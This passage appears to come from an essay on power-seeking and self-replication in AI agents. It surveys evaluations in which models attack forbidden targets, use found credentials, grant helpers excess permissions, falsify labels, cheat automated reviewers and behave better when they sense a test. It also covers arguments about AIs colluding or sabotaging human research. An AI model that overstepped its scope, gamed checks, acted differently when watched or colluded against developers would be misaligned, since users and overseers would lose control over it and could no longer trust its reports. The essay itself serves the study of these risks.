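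In a subset of runs where Astra was more likely to overstep, its written reasoning always addressed what was in scope, so it had not simply overlooked the question. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%). It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and was sometimes right about the flaws it pointed out. If it attacks only what it correctly believes to be fake, we can learn much less from these results about how it would act in a real environment. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated, then went out of scope.

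OpenAI ran a related test with a control for how hard a model was willing to work for a forbidden prize. It designed the test after earlier OpenAI models took unsanctioned actions in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers chose some extremely hard hacking problems and hid a second copy of the flag in the surrounding equipment, which the model was not authorized to attack. Getting that copy took about as much effort as solving an easier problem in the same collection. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden equipment in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, although it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time.

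Allies are also a form of power, and Sol seems to have considered looking for some. In a sample of its runs on these problems, 43% included speculation about whether other AI agents were present and how to contact them. The figure for Astra was under 4%, and Astra arguably attempted contact in 0.2% of cases.

### Is it becoming less common?

Nearly all of OpenAI's own comparisons of the two models show a difference in the same direction. These results, except for the second office figure, come from tests without the usual safeguards or from replayed work.

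| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get past a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or evaded a block by a supervising model | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked the forbidden copy of the flag | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a policy on when to ask permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Drew a serious flag on a replayed coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% |

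The test in the last row is closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, had each model continue them in a simulated workspace, and used a monitor to flag conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one case, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a service's secret credential and used it to read workplace messages. In another, Astra set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks and gave it far more permissions than the job needed, without asking.

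OpenAI attributes such conduct to overeagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. The monitor found no action by either model that was part of a broader misaligned plan. This fits the modest version of Goal Pursuit, in which agents take whatever extra access the job seems to need, but doesn't support Thorstad's catastrophic version. Although the monitor flagged Astra less often than Sol overall, it flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials, which are about the most useful resource an agent can find on someone else's computer.

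Contrary to the general trend, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra took unsanctioned action more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the earlier GPT-5.5. Both findings could be right. OpenAI's training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions in many other tasks, and Astra may have learned from this to leave a nearby forbidden target alone, but AISI gave it a whole simulated internet and more ways to succeed. A more capable model can also find attacks that an older one would never have tried, so its rate of unsanctioned action may rise even if it is no more willing to overstep.

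Evidence from the newest models is mixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the two GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. He considers this a regression because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model showed less risky behavior on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6. But in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests.

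### What models make of the tests

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and newer models recognize more tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. In Apollo's simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo thinks low rates of misbehavior are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model so often showed awareness of being evaluated and testing lasted only three days.

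Suppose a model oversteps in 30% of runs when it doesn't think its conduct is under test, and in 6% when it does. If it recognizes half the tests, the measured rate will be

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 6% = 18%

If its successor has the same tendencies but recognizes 90% of the tests, the measured rate will fall to 8.4%. The company could report that overreach had dropped by more than half, even though nothing had changed for its customers.

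Claude Fable 5.2 may be doing something like this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs in a test environment, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and taking a shortcut isn't the same as gaining power, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

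Yet awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, compares six models' decisions about how to respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted its success rate in opposite directions.

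That would explain why peralice's single line worked, since the line stated what the benchmark measured. It also fits the Gemini result. A model may overstep more than it would in real work if it treats a scenario as a test of skill, and less if it treats it as a test of conduct. The hacking results could therefore overstate how much models overstep in ordinary use, and the office results could understate it.

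Developers can partly correct for this. When OpenAI looked only at replayed coding tasks in which neither model had voiced suspicion of a test, Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But a model can suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic also uses tools that read its models' internal states to look for signs of awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored high on awareness that shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

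### Learning from stories about AI

Language models are trained on a lot of fiction and AI safety writing about machines that resist shutdown and seize control. A model that predicts what an AI would do might draw on this material. If so, it could behave as Omohundro predicted partly because his predictions were in its training data.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training four language models from scratch on different texts. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each was trained on about 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One model was trained on ordinary text. Another was trained on text filtered with a list of blocked terms, which removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other nonhuman minds. The last two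 were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The bad action, such as gaining resources, avoiding shutdown or deceiving an overseer, was always useful for many goals. The researchers based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and similar sources, and wrote the invented documents to match those scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the documents' effect carried over to other scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose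 the bad action, averaged over eight ways of presenting each question.

| What the model read | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that training a model on text about AI affects how it predicts an AI will act, because the researchers changed that text and kept the rest of the training nearly the same. Stories of good conduct reduced bad choices on both sets of scenarios, while stories of bad conduct increased them only slightly on the scenarios they matched and not at all on the others. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% could partly reflect confusion.

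Some of the influence remained after later training. The researchers trained all four models further on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model originally trained on ordinary text then chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the one originally trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model originally trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to target.

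Adding the good stories only in the last 1% of the initial training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, and the extra text lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. But these models were too weak to use tools or carry out a plan, and they only picked one of two written actions in a single step. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which leading developers now use heavily and which rewards a model for finding means that work.

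### Planning or imitation?

If a model takes power because power is useful, it should do so more when the task is hard and extra power would help, and stop when extra power would be useless. If the model is imitating stories, its behavior should depend instead on how closely its situation resembles a story. It might then resist being replaced even when its replacement would do the job well.

Imitation explains Anthropic's blackmail results at least as well as planning does. The control runs, in which models faced no threat and behaved peacefully, don't separate the two explanations, because stories about machines that fight back also begin with a threat. The pretraining experiment used similar written dilemmas and shows that what a model has read can change its answers to them. Neither experiment shows that models have worked out for themselves why survival is useful.

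Sol's attacks on the second flag are harder to explain by stories about AI. The equipment mattered only because it held a spare copy of the flag that the task required, and machines in stories don't seek such things. The same is true of the credential that Astra used to investigate duplicate notifications. A model could have learned these methods from what people write about breaking into things and cutting corners at work, but it still had to work out that they would help with its task, which is planning even if it was learned from human examples.

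It matters which explanation is right because they suggest different remedies. If the behavior comes from stories in the training text, changing that text should do a lot to prevent it. If the behavior arises because it is useful, training for success may bring it back even after the text is changed. One could test this by taking the model that Tice and colleagues trained on text about well-behaved AIs, or a more capable model trained the same way, and rewarding it only for success on hard tasks, with forbidden resources within reach. If it began to take them, the stories it had read would be an unlikely cause.

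## Why would agents with many different goals make more agents?

In one of OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra set up a helper to run every hour and fix failing code checks. Agents with very different goals could also get work done by creating helpers. The forest agent might build firefighters, and the paperclip agent might build factory managers. But a new agent uses energy and materials that its maker could use for a faster computer or a thicker wall.

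The goal must also be one that somebody else can help to achieve. A thousand copies would help Omohundro's chess robot a lot if it wanted machines like itself to win as many games as possible. If it wanted to win in person, the copies' wins wouldn't count, although a copy could still help indirectly by earning money for chess lessons. Goals like making paperclips or growing a forest are simpler, because it doesn't matter who does the work.

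### Dividing the work

Suppose that several agents can share 90% of a job equally, but one of them has to do the remaining 10% alone. Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, tells us how much faster N agents will finish than one if F is the share of the job that they can divide:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − F) + F/N)

Ten agents finish this job about 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred finish it about 9.2 times as fast. Adding more agents can never make it ten times as fast. If they could divide only half the job, ten agents would finish it only about 1.8 times as fast as one.

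Real teams do worse than this. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) points out that language models coordinate in ordinary language, which is less precise than the protocols that computers use. To see the effect, suppose that each agent on the team adds 1% of the original job's time in messages and checking. The job then takes this fraction of its original time:

0.1 + 0.9/N + 0.01 × N

Nine or ten agents would finish fastest, in 29% of the time one agent would need alone. A hundred agents would take 111% of that time, longer than the single agent. If coordination took a hundredth as much time, the fastest team would have about 95 members.

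Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work as an organization in which a chief executive can hire and fire up to eight specialists. All of them run on the same model with different instructions, and they share files and a message board. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% as a full team. But when the researchers let a single agent write as much as a whole team, it recovered about four fifths of the team's average gain across a set of benchmarks. The team's main advantage was that it reached similar scores about three times faster. An agent with enough time could often think for longer instead of creating more agents.

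The work also has to be easy to divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team given the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent.

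In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a project that involved both kinds of work. Sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. They could work in parallel again only after Carlini used an existing compiler for most of the kernel's files, which let each agent look for different bugs in the rest.

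There is no fixed limit on the size of a useful team. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, gave eight software tasks to teams of one to 32 agents. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, but the total rose with every increase in team size. If the results were equally good, one agent would have done the same work with the least text. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), going from ten agents to 20 generally raised the total output of competent models but made each agent less efficient. GPT-5-mini's efficiency fell from 95.1% to 30.3%.

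Better organization can raise the limit. A team of 32 agents has 496 communication links if every agent talks to every other, but only 31 if they all go through one coordinator on the team. During training, Zarov and colleagues' organizations increased the share of team leaders among their hires from about 1% to 11% on software-building tasks. Zarov and colleagues also report that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

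All this is evidence that extra agents can be useful. Because people set up these teams, it isn't evidence that an agent would make more agents unprompted. This reason for making agents favors delegates that the maker can dismiss when the job is done. A copy may be the most convenient delegate, because nobody has to train it.

### Surviving a loss

Omohundro argues that an agent has reason to spread copies of itself around because no single accident can then destroy them all. Suppose accidents have a 10% chance of destroying each copy over the next century, independently of the others. The chance of losing all n copies is then 0.1^n, so having three copies instead of one reduces it from one in ten to one in a thousand.

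But exact copies have the same weaknesses. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy every copy at once, such as a virus that exploits a bug they all share. The chance of losing everything is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1^n

With three copies this is about 1.1%, and even a thousand copies cannot bring it below 1%. To get it lower, the maker would need to give some agents a different design or fix the bug.

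An agent can sometimes protect its goal against loss by storing an inactive copy of itself. Omohundro also expects systems to store their data in several places and check it for errors. A stored copy uses hardly any energy and protects the goal just as well as an active one, provided that something survives to start it in time. That could be another agent, or just a timer that starts the copy if the original stops sending a signal. Protection against loss therefore favors exact copies, most of which can stay switched off.

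An agent that knows it will end before its work is done has a similar reason to make a successor. Suppose the forest agent wants its forest to last a thousand years, but its computers will wear out in fifty. It has reason to make a successor that will later make its own. This reason disappears if the agent can easily repair itself or move to new computers. It is also weak if the remaining work needs no judgment, because an automatic pump might then be enough.

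As Bostrom noted, it may matter little to a software agent whether a particular body survives, as long as something goes on pursuing its goals. The agent could therefore make a successor, which need not be a copy, since an improved version might pursue those goals better. But the successor's goals have to match the agent's very closely, because an agent that no longer exists can't correct its successor the way a surviving one can dismiss a disloyal delegate.

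### Why paperclips need guards

In a 2026 essay on his blog, *Structure and Guarantees*, MIT computer science professor Adam Chlipala argues that a competent AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would invest heavily in flexible intelligence as well as in paperclips. Paperclips can't fight back against threats, and the AI will face some that neither it nor its designers foresaw, because there is so much we don't know about the universe. Chlipala thinks that higher intelligence evolved to deal with surprises too great for instinct, such as a new kind of ice age. He admits that an AI whose designers had specified its goal badly might overlook these risks.

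So far, the AI might need only one enormous brain. Chlipala's next step comes from the design of computer systems, where it helps to move computation close to the relevant information if communication is slow. Trading firms, for example, pay to keep their computers near the exchanges. Similarly, a threat to the AI's territory could appear almost anywhere, and the area under attack might not have time to wait for orders. Chlipala takes an example from Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, in which tiny robots spread secretly through space and wait for a signal to attack.

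Suppose a threat appears at a colony ten light-years from the AI's central computer. The news takes ten years to reach the center and an order takes another ten to come back, so the colony waits twenty years for help even if the center decides instantly. The center can deal with a threat that takes thirty years to become dangerous, but if the threat takes only five, the order will arrive fifteen years too late.

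More generally, if threats take T years to mature, a center can protect only places within T/2 light-years. For five-year threats, this is 2.5 light-years, which is not far enough to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. We can also work out roughly how many decision-makers a territory needs. Against four-year threats, each one can guard a sphere with a radius of two light-years. A territory with a radius of ten light-years then needs at least

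(10/2)³ = 125

decision-makers to cover it completely. Against two-year threats it needs at least 1,000. On a single planet, distance matters much less. A light signal could travel to the other side of the Earth and back in about 0.13 seconds, which is slow for a trading firm but fast enough for most other purposes.

The delay means that something local has to act, but not necessarily something intelligent. If the center can foresee a threat, it can send instructions in advance, just as we can install sprinklers before a fire. A local mind is needed only for threats that develop too quickly for the center to respond and are too unfamiliar for a fixed rule to handle. Chlipala's argument therefore depends on threats being hard to foresee as well as on the center being far away.

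Chlipala expects these local minds to differ from one another. Each would find different conditions when it arrived and have reason to prepare for different dangers. Each mind could carry all the knowledge the AI had gathered anywhere, but one that kept only what it needed could make routine decisions with algorithms that use less computation. He expects that a faction that specialized this way would tend to defeat one that didn't.

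This reason for making agents applies if conditions differ from place to place and change slowly enough for local knowledge to stay useful. It is a reason to make delegates with different skills or information, but not necessarily different kinds of mind. The specialists that Zarov and colleagues trained differed only in their instructions and experience. Specialization also makes the team more vulnerable to losses, because an expert on one region may be a poor replacement for an expert on another.

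Chlipala concludes that the local minds would be distinct individuals. In his view, we regard a system as an individual when its parts cooperate so well that we can almost always describe it as pursuing a single goal. Cells in a human body usually meet this test, but people in a society often don't. Minds light-years apart would struggle to meet it, because they would have different information and would often have to act before they could compare it.

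He expects the objection that these minds would not be true individuals because they would all have the same fundamental goal. He answers that almost any two humans share more than 99.5% of their DNA, and that identical twins are two people even if they give the same answers to a survey about values. The twins example supports his point well, but the DNA figure is less relevant because people with very similar DNA can have opposite goals.

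Many different goals, pursued competently, could therefore lead to a universe full of diverse minds. Chlipala sees this as a possible upside of instrumental convergence, since Kurzweil and others hope that intelligence will spread through lifeless matter. He says that protecting humans is a separate problem. He also leaves open how much matter would become minds and how much would become paperclips. The split would depend on the pressure to respond quickly to new threats.

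### Would such minds be worth having?

One reader of the essay was not reassured by the thought of minds that only made paperclips, because they might not be conscious in the way humans are, or have anything we would call fun. Chlipala replied that we can think of evolution as an optimizer whose goals most of us don't share, yet it produced us and we matter. He also argued that key elements of human experience help creatures survive and reproduce, so designed minds should have similar mechanisms.

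The reader found this somewhat comforting, but noted that the minds might instead live with extreme worry and stress, depending on how the original AI designed them. The reader would prefer an empty universe to one full of minds that make paperclips and suffer from anxiety.

Another reader suggested that the AI might keep its local minds in constant torment if that produced paperclips faster. Chlipala asked how to define torment for minds unlike ours, and whether every negative reward in training would count. This is a reasonable question, but even without a precise definition we can see that a mind could be both useful to its maker and miserable. For example, if fear makes guards more alert, the paperclip AI has a reason to make its guards afraid.

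The same reader objected that the AI would have to keep its offshoots' goals from drifting from its own in every unexpected situation. Chlipala answered that specifying goals may matter less than we thought if many starting points lead to a universe full of diverse individuals. That doesn't help an AI that wants paperclips, though it may reassure somebody who wants such a universe. His comparison with evolution illustrates the problem, since many people use contraception and few care about leaving as many descendants as possible. If the local minds came to care as little about paperclips, the AI would have been wrong to create those minds.

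### Independent judgment and independent goals

All these reasons for making agents depend on the new agents serving the maker's goal. A worker that leaves to do something else does not speed up the original job, and if the only survivor of a disaster wants something different, nobody is left to pursue the maker's goal. A distant guard needs enough freedom to decide how to defend the paperclips, but the maker gains nothing from letting it value something other than paperclips. In the age of sail, a merchant captain could be out of contact for months, so the ship's owners might let him choose the route and negotiate prices on their behalf.

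An agent can benefit from another agent with different goals, as a client benefits from a hired lawyer. But it can often hire one that already exists, and if it has to make one, it would usually do better to make a loyal one that doesn't need to be paid. An independent agent may be more useful than a loyal one in some unusual situations, but we would need a separate argument to show that these are common enough to make creating independent agents a convergent instrumental goal.

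An agent also has less reason to make another delegate when it already has many. Once a neighborhood has a competent guard and a few backups, another guard may not be worth the resources it uses. An AI that kept expanding would need more guards, but only because it had more territory to protect. If it stopped expanding, it might need only replacements.

### Why people have children

Humans make independent offspring, sometimes for instrumental reasons such as help on a farm or support in old age. But a baby needs years of care before it can do useful work, and its parents can't choose the goals it will have as an adult. Someone who only wanted help with this year's harvest would hire an adult. People who don't need such help also have children, and many would be disappointed if their child wanted only to carry out their plans.

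Evolution explains this better, because creatures inclined to mate and care for their young tended to leave more descendants, whether or not they planned to. An oak produces acorns without any plan. Bostrom says it would not be very surprising if an evolved alien had motives concerned with reproduction or protecting its offspring. An artificial mind, by contrast, need not care about these things for their own sake "even to the slightest degree".

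Some people do plan carefully to have children, but their plans often serve final desires. Bostrom describes someone who decides to have a child and expects to come to value it for its own sake, even though they don't particularly value the future child now or like children. They may want to become a person who cares about somebody else in this way, or they may want the experiences and social role of a parent and accept that their goals will change. An agent that wanted only paperclips would have neither reason to become a parent, and it would have good reason to avoid a change that made it care about something else.

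## Why might an agent decline to make a successor?

A person or machine that makes a capable agent faces the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of getting the new agent to want the right things. If the paperclip agent builds a factory manager that turns out to care about steel, the two will compete for metal, and a very clever manager will win. An artificial agent may therefore sometimes do best not to make a successor.

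Suppose a faithful successor would be worth 10 to its maker, an unfaithful one would do 50 worth of damage, and building one costs 1 either way. If p is the probability that the successor is faithful, building it pays when

10p − 50(1 − p) − 1 > 0

This requires p to be above 51/60, or 85%, so a maker that was 80% sure of its successor should not build it. In general, the threshold is (L + C)/(G + L), where G is the gain from a faithful successor, L is the loss from an unfaithful one and C is the cost of building it. The threshold falls to 40% if the loss is only 5, as it might be for a weak helper that its maker can switch off. An agent can therefore have good reason to make simple helpers freely but hesitate to make anything more capable than itself.

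### Why an AI might not want to improve itself

Writers on AI risk have usually assumed that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that most such AIs would have good reason not to. He accepts the orthogonality thesis, the convergence hypothesis and the claim that alignment is hard, as those writers do. But if these claims imply that a smarter AI would be dangerous to humans who build it, they also imply that it would be dangerous to an AI that builds it. Joshua Gans had earlier made a similar case with economic models, assuming that an AI could not solve alignment and could improve itself only by making narrower systems specialized in gaining power. Salib tries to do without those assumptions.

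In one thought experiment, an AI called AI1, which people trained to make paperclips, is considering building a more capable AI2. Giving AI2 a different job, such as collecting steel, is clearly risky because AI2 might take apart the hardware that AI1 runs on. Giving AI2 a copy of AI1's objective function, the rule that scored AI1's work in training, may be no safer. If the rule credits each AI only for its own paperclips, AI2 would be a stronger rival to AI1.

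AI1 could instead tie both of them to a single score, or retrain itself on that score and so become AI2. This can also fail, because an agent may not value what its training rewarded. For example, AI1 might have earned its rewards by bending wire, and come to value bending metal into paperclips. AI2 might discover that casting them is faster, and come to value casting. AI2 would then score higher, but AI1 would consider the metal it used wasted. AI1 also couldn't easily copy its preference for bending into AI2 if training had scattered that preference across billions of parameters in a way nobody knows how to read.

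Whether an AI holds back for this reason depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the systems it makes.

| Order | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves itself until it sees the risk, then stops to work on alignment |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves itself without a pause |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it has solved alignment |
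| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely. To see the risk, an AI only needs to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it must also be very good at AI research. Alignment is harder still, because few of the ways to build a capable AI produce a faithful one. When he wrote, most people could follow the argument for AI risk, few could advance the technology, and nobody had solved alignment. GPT-4 could also explain the risk, but it was not yet much good at AI research. Salib would find it reassuring if alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, because humans can already improve AI and should then solve alignment soon.

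He predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". That condition makes the prediction hard to test, because developers decide when to train the next model.

The argument also depends on AI1 knowing its own goals better than it could know AI2's. If nobody can read AI1's goals from its parameters, AI1 probably can't either. It might infer from its own conduct that it likes bending metal, but it could similarly learn something about AI2 by watching a trial version at work. This would be weaker evidence, since a clever AI2 would have reason to behave well while AI1 was watching. But even an imperfect test helps. If it catches 80% of unfaithful successors before release and never rejects a faithful one, the threshold for building falls from 85% to 55%.

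AI1 must also care about the distant future. An agent that wanted only to finish a piece of code today would lose nothing if a model it had trained pursued a different goal next year. AIs with long-term goals therefore have the most reason to avoid making a successor, and also the most reason to seek power.

### Copies and faster computers

An agent could expand without training a new mind by running millions of exact copies of itself, each with its current goals. Salib replies that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways none of their members intended. He adds that if the agent's goal is about itself, such as bending as much metal as it personally can, each copy will seek the metal for its own bending. He expects such goals to be the default because training normally rewards an AI for what it does, not for what others do.

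But an AI that trained alone would have earned the same rewards whether it valued all bent metal or only metal it bent itself, so the rewards don't determine which it learns to want. Similarly, the agent in CoinRun could have wanted either the coin or the end of the level. If the AI values all bent metal, its copies are allies because they also bend metal.

Suppose a copy is 99% likely to be faithful. It is less useful than an improved mind, with a gain of 4, but also less dangerous, with a loss of 10, and again costs 1. It is worth

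0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 10 − 1 = 2.86

If the maker can create only one successor, the improved mind must be worth more than 2.86, rather than more than zero. This raises the required fidelity from 85% to about 90%.

AI1 could also move to faster hardware. Salib considers this a limited and fairly safe improvement. He points out that AI1 might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and that a mind running at enormous speed might start to want different things. An AI that could rent computers would not need the factory. His argument is therefore more useful for predicting which successors a careful agent will prefer than for showing that it will make none.

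### When somebody else will build anyway

So far, declining has cost the maker nothing. Suppose instead that a rival is going to build a stronger agent, and that the maker expects to lose 30 if it has no improved successor of its own. Building now pays when

10p − 50(1 − p) − 1 > −30

which requires p to be above only 35%. A successor that would have been a reckless gamble in peacetime becomes the lesser risk.

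Salib recognizes that an arms race could push AIs into improving themselves, but thinks they might coordinate to hold back more easily than humans do, because there would be very few of them at first, they could show one another their code, and exact copies could infer each other's plans. They might even sabotage human research with corrupted data and hidden bugs, partly because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

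The idea of showing code fits badly with the rest of his argument. To trust a rival's code, an AI has to understand what that code will lead the rival to do. An AI that could do this could probably also check whether its own successor would be faithful, which would give it less reason to abstain. The prospect of replacement is also a doubtful reason for abstaining. If developers are going to replace AI1 next year whatever it does, AI1 might prefer to help train the replacement and pass on some of its goals.

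### When AI works on alignment

An AI that could align its successors would have no need to wait, so Salib's argument holds only to the extent that AIs find alignment hard. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false).

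Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read about earlier methods, propose one of its own, train a small model with it for about half an hour, and check the model's scores on several public tests. The agents could not see the test questions or use a stronger model's answers as training data. The researchers threw out any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

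The best methods reduced all ten faults. The gains carried over to a test the agents had not known about and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples and brought it close to the released model's scores on the ten faults.

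The comparison with humans favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had one try and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have done well by luck. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a better score, and others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. A maker that delegates its alignment research to other agents has to be able to trust those agents too.

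The bigger limitation for AI1 is that the study covers only faults that people already know how to measure, in models that were, in the main experiments, much weaker than the agents repairing them, whereas AI1 has to judge a more capable mind, which may one day face situations that AI1 cannot test in advance. The trial with Sonnet 5 comes closer to AI1's situation, but it also measured only the ten known faults, by standards that humans had chosen. So AIs can already do useful alignment work, but nobody has shown that they could make a more capable successor keep their own goals.

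### Small errors over many generations

An agent that trusts its immediate successor still has to consider later generations, which may not keep its goals. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of passing on the original agent's goals, independently of the others, and lost goals are never recovered. The chance that the goals survive n generations is then 0.99^n, which is about 50% for 70 generations.

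| Fidelity per generation | After 10 generations | After 70 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 93% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% | 49% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 3% | less than 0.1% |
| 85% | 20% | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

How much this matters depends on how often the agent replaces itself. If the forest agent's computers last fifty years, it needs nineteen successors to look after the forest for a thousand years. At 99% fidelity, the last one has an 83% chance of still caring about trees. An AI that rewrote itself every day would go through seventy generations in ten weeks.

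The bottom row of the table uses the break-even figure from the original decision. If every agent in a line made a successor at those odds, the founder's goals would have a one in five chance of lasting ten generations. A founder that foresees its successors taking these risks should require better odds before making the first one.

Goals may also drift gradually. If each successor's goals differ slightly from its maker's, and the differences are all in the same direction, such as toward goals that are easier to learn, seventy generations will produce seventy times the drift of one. If the differences are random, they partly cancel, and the typical drift is about √70, or 8.4, times as large.

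One remedy for goal drift is for each generation to check itself against a record of AI1's goals instead of against its own maker, as a scribe might copy the original manuscript instead of the latest copy. But AI1 must be able to read its own goals to write the record, and later agents must be able to read the record correctly.

### Can a maker prove that its successor is sound?

Ideally, an agent would prove that its successor could be trusted before making it. In 2013, the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that try to do this. They called them "tiling agents" because each agent approves a successor of the same pattern, which approves another in turn, like a tile repeated across a floor.

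Suppose the paperclip agent acts only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action will not destroy the factory. It wants a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Because it cannot foresee every action of a more capable successor, it tries to reason in general terms that the successor will do only what it has proved safe, that whatever the successor proves from these axioms is true, and that whatever the successor does will therefore be safe.

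An agent might decline to make a successor because it can't prove that the successor's proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, applies to formal systems strong enough to reason about arithmetic and their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 1 = 2. So a consistent system can't prove that all its own proofs are reliable, and an agent using that system can't prove it of a successor that uses the same one.

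The proof relies on a sentence, L, which reads "if the system can prove L, then P". Suppose the system trusts its own proofs of P. If it can prove L, it can also confirm that it has proved L, and from these two facts it can prove P. Since it trusts its proofs of P, P is true. The system has now shown that if it can prove L, then P. This is L itself, so the system has proved L, and P follows. The reasoning works for any statement P, including false ones.

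LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the Löbian obstacle as the inability to form this kind of trust. A maker can get around it by giving its successor weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But then every generation has to be weaker than the last, so an agent that began with ten layers of extra axioms would run out after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

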